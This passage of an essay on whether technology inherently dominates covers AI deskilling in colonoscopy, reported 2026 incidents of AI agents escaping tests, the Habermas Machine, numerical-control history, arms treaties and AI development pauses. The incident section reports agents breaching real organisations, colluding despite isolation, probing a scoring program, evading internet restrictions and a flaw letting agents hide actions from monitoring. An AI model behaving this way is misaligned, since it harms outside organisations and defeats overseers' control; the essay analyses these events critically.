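A study in Poland caused alarm in 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

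Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found a different result in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

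| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly did better with the AI, while the experienced ones gained nothing from it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. They had hoped the less experienced doctors' improvement would last, but could not show that it had.

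This is only moderately good evidence that the doctors lost no skill. Three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss. By then, about two years had passed on average since these doctors' first examination in the study. They might have improved considerably in that time without AI, in which case a result of no change could hide a loss.

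The two studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured how they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people might lose skill while they use AI and regain it once they stop. In that case, a hospital could protect its doctors' skills by making them work without AI at regular intervals. The evidence gives some support to Anders's worry, but not to his belief that the effect is fixed.

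### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents took serious actions that nobody had wanted, whereas police forces and chatbot users at least wanted something from the AI they used.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

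On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April. It said the tests had been misconfigured.

Misconfiguration is part of the explanation, since a properly sealed test would have kept the agents away from real organisations. In some cases it may be nearly the whole explanation. If engineers tell an agent to break into a set of computers and mistakenly connect it to real organisations' computers, the agent can do a great deal of damage just by following its instructions. That would be a familiar kind of accident, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about permissions and monitoring would be the right response.

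It explains less about the Hugging Face attack. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had not asked for this, but knowing how a score is calculated helps with almost any attempt to raise it. This fits Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence and is better evidence for it than a fictional scenario in which researchers tempt a model to misbehave.

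Even so, the attack supports only a narrow version of the thesis. These agents were taking a test of their ability to break into computers, so their method was close to what their developers had asked for. They seem to have been trying to get information about a test, which is very different from seeking lasting power. About 500 of the agents did not join in, and it would be useful to know why.

Competitive haste is harder to establish. It would explain why two of the best-resourced AI companies made serious mistakes about containment within a few months of each other. With the Uber car, however, investigators learned why the engineers had turned off the emergency braking. Until somebody publishes comparable evidence about the companies' internal decisions on these tests, haste is only a reasonable suspicion.

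A later incident suggests that repairing one faulty test will not be enough. On 20 September, after OpenAI had paused some of its training and tightened its controls, an agent in one of its training runs got past the restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Researchers could learn more by repeating such tests in properly sealed simulations, with agents trained in different ways. If agents trained to stay within their instructions left the simulated outsiders alone, the fault would lie in how companies train agents. If capable agents attacked the outsiders whatever their training, the case that the danger lies in optimisation itself would be much stronger.

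For now, the incidents count against the idea that harm comes only from bad users, because the people who ran the tests meant no harm. They also support the selective claim for one kind of AI, agents that pursue a score with little supervision. But they are not yet cases of domination, because Hugging Face had more recourse than the man refused disability benefit. It could detect the intruders, tell the public and demand an explanation from OpenAI.

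### The Habermas Machine

If AI favoured domination whoever used it, attempts to use it for democratic purposes should fail or backfire. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such attempt in the *Science* paper "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation". They called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas.

The system asks each member of a small group to write an opinion on a question, for example about immigration or the minimum wage. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents the statement with the best predicted rankings across the group. The members then write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the statement.

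More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of minority views as well as what most members thought.

The margin of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The machine did not check whether anyone's opinion rested on a false belief. Google DeepMind was also testing its own system, as Anthropic was in the study of Claude.

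Claude and the Habermas Machine are both language models whose makers trained them partly on what people approve of. A chatbot can win a user's approval by flattery, but a statement that flattered one member of a divided group would annoy the others, so the Habermas Machine had to produce statements that people who disagreed could all accept. This supports Feenberg's view that the same technology can serve different social ends if people change what they require of it.

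Habermas himself might have had doubts, because he thought people should justify their views to one another, and these participants wrote to a machine and read what it wrote back. Anders could have made the same complaint about the groups as about the family in front of the television. The groups reached more agreement, but they may have had less practice at working it out themselves. Researchers could test this by having groups that had used the machine settle their next question without it.

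The machine also gave its participants no power. The statements they agreed on bound nobody, and they had no say in how the system chose between drafts. A government that used such a system to consult the public could adjust the system to favour the statements it preferred, and citizens would find this harder to notice than bias in a human chairman.

Later projects have come closer to real decisions. In 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about its next 25 years. About 8,000 people took part online, suggesting improvements and voting on one another's suggestions. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort and summarise the results. Many more people took part than could have spoken at a public meeting, and anyone could compare the summary with the votes. But the consultation was advisory, so county officials still decided which ideas to adopt.

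## Whether the direction of technology can be changed: the evidence

The Habermas Machine and the Kentucky consultation used AI for democratic purposes, but neither changed what the leading companies were building. If technology is inherently dominating, attempts to change its direction should fail before long, whether people redesign a machine or agree to hold it back. If the domination comes from historical conditions or from competition, such attempts should sometimes work, and we should be able to say when.

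### Two ways to automate a machinist

In 1946 and 1947, engineers at General Electric built a machine tool that recorded a machinist's movements as he cut the first part by hand, then played them back. The rival to this method, called record-playback, was numerical control, in which a programmer turned a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutting tool. Both methods automated the cutting, but record-playback still required a skilled machinist for each new part, while numerical control required a programmer, who could work in an office and report to management.

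In *Forces of Production* (1984), the American historian David Noble argues that numerical control won for reasons other than quality or price. It came from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rather than a factory, and the US Air Force created the market for it. According to a summary of his essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines performed poorly because their designers underestimated machinists' unwritten knowledge, and small firms could not afford the machines. Without the Air Force's money, the method might well have failed.

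This is good evidence that cost did not determine the choice, but it doesn't show that control did. For that, Noble relies partly on what people in the industry told him. At General Electric he heard that record-playback let the machinist set the pace of work, while numerical control let management set it. He also describes an experiment at the company's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, where machinists ran a group of numerically controlled machines without a foreman from the late 1960s. On his account the work went well, but managers ended the experiment rather than extend it. It is hard to see why they would have done so if they cared only about output.

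The Air Force also had a reason unrelated to unions. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut by hand, and a recording can only repeat cuts that a machinist has already made. Record-playback also had technical faults. These are much weaker reasons against using record-playback in a factory that made simple brackets, where any competent machinist could have cut the first one.

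The Society for the History of Technology recalls that Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception". In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both thought it too gloomy. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, wrote that the aerospace firms Noble had studied, which separated programming from cutting, owned fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most of the machines were in small workshops, where Kuttner thought they made the work more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

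Kuttner was describing what happened once the machines had spread, and Noble was explaining why the Air Force and General Electric chose them, so both could be right. But Kuttner does refute the argument that Noble's history shows numerical control deskills workers by its nature. Noble's own research in Norway is also evidence against that argument. At Kongsberg, a state-owned arms factory, agreements from the 1970s gave the union a say in new computer systems, and machinists corrected the programs at their machines. American managers often kept machinists away from the same kind of controls.

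So the machinists' freedom depended heavily on who had authority in the factory. This supports Feenberg against the claim that technology is inherently dominating, since the Norwegians did not have to abandon automation. However, record-playback did not come back. By the time small computers made numerical control cheap, an industry of programmers and suppliers had grown up around it. The machinists at Kongsberg, like the users of the Minitel, changed a technology that others had already chosen.

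### A treaty that held and a treaty that one side evaded

After a redesign, the owners still have a working machine, but restraint means doing without something they could have. Anders thought that people in a technological age would be incapable of such restraint. Weapons are a severe test of his view, because a country that gives one up may find that its enemy has not.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections: the Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. Inspections mattered because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake from a distance. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect, so the three governments banned the tests they could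 detect from outside. None of them has exploded a nuclear weapon in the air since. France and China refused to sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The ban held partly because it restricted so little. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing, nearly all of them underground, and kept improving its weapons. Later restraint was more impressive. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never come into force, yet between 1998 and 2025 only North Korea tested openly. By then the older nuclear powers had the results of hundreds of tests, and a worldwide network of stations could detect quite small explosions.

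The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was more ambitious, because it banned the weapons themselves, but it gave no country the right to inspect another. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

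A weapon's military value depends partly on what each side suspects about the other. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, largely because a country with nuclear weapons had little need for it. His decision fits the common claim that countries give up weapons of little military value. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but came to the opposite conclusion, and some scientists in its programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections would have reduced this suspicion.

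The two treaties suggest that restraint is more likely to last if others can see a violation and each side gives up little by complying, though two cases cannot prove a general rule. Neither condition would matter if the technology itself compelled people to use it.

Limits on AI would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Governments also expect AI to matter a great deal in war, which makes limits harder to agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared a speed limit on AI that improves itself to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he called such a limit only just possible. The comparison is a little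 optimistic, because satellites can easily count missile silos.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatories at one count. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

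Some companies have slowed their AI development. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and moved resources to safety. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models altogether when another agent got past the restrictions on its internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

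Anthropic went further in one respect by delaying a model it had not begun to train. It postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. Avery Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the decision. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its behaviour. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January.

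These decisions count against Anders's claim that what can be made must be made, at least if he meant it literally. Both companies stopped even though they had the chips, money and staff to continue. OpenAI also cut off internet access for its training, and Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work.

### Why the pauses were short

OpenAI's pause may have lasted only 11 days because the company feared its competitors, or because it had finished the repairs. OpenAI's account favours the second explanation. The company said it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and then restarted. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that later in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, found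 in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

In November, Anthropic began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposed for everyone. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new rule, but competition probably explains much of it. In its prospectus, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

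A six-week delay also loses more progress than it used to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a three-month delay once did. This comparison overstates the loss, since the smaller projects continued and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

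The newsletter's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pre-training starts. Its author accepts that the delay is probably real, because the company disclosed it in the prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a competitor who can't check a delay has little reason to match it, and the Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness.

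In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. The other two steps in his plan require agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Infobae objected that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do by itself was to let others watch. This was fair in September, but the November delay partly answers it. The evaluators had started work by November, though Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

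Competition may not be the only reason the companies want to keep developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but he also expects AI to bring great benefits and believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether competition is what keeps Anthropic from stopping. If he would not support such a pause, the company would go on building even without competitors, and Dafoe's mechanism explains less than it seems to.

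### Governments and brakes

A common delay would need the support of governments, above all those of the United States and China. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, the Associated Press reported, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

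On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and a company could comply fully without slowing the training of any model. The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step towards what the employees had asked for, but it doesn't give the two countries a way to set a common pace.

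By the end of November the companies were asking for more than the government had offered. Amodei wanted officials to be able to block the training of models that fell short of safety standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Neither proposal was close to becoming law. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI gave no threshold or timetable, and that Amodei named no bill or sponsor for his speed limit. It also cites a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in October. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of very serious harm.

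A joint slowdown could concentrate power. OpenAI's statement says that competition helps prevent this, and companies that agreed on a common pace would compete less. In the United States they would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, and a few large firms could then decide how fast everyone else may develop AI. An elected legislature could set the pace instead, and voters who disliked the result could remove the legislators responsible.

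### Selection and reversal

The pauses of 2026 are too short to test Dafoe's selection mechanism. No competitor overtakes a company in 11 days. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. A company that stopped for two years and was still among the leaders would be evidence against Dafoe. The test ban shows that governments can sometimes suspend the mechanism, but only where they can detect cheating.

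Marcuse believed that technology would not change direction without a political reversal, but the cases here required much less. The Norwegian machinists won control over their programs in a country that kept its market economy, and the governments that stopped atmospheric tests had been running the arms race themselves. Marcuse could reply that neither case changed what the technology was for, since Kongsberg still made weapons and the nuclear powers still made bombs.

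His reply also applies to the AI companies. Their managers decided when to stop and when to start again, and they stopped in order to build the same kind of system more safely. More than a thousand of their employees asked the government for a way to slow down, but did not claim a say in what the companies build. The machinists at Kongsberg had at least a say in the programs they ran.
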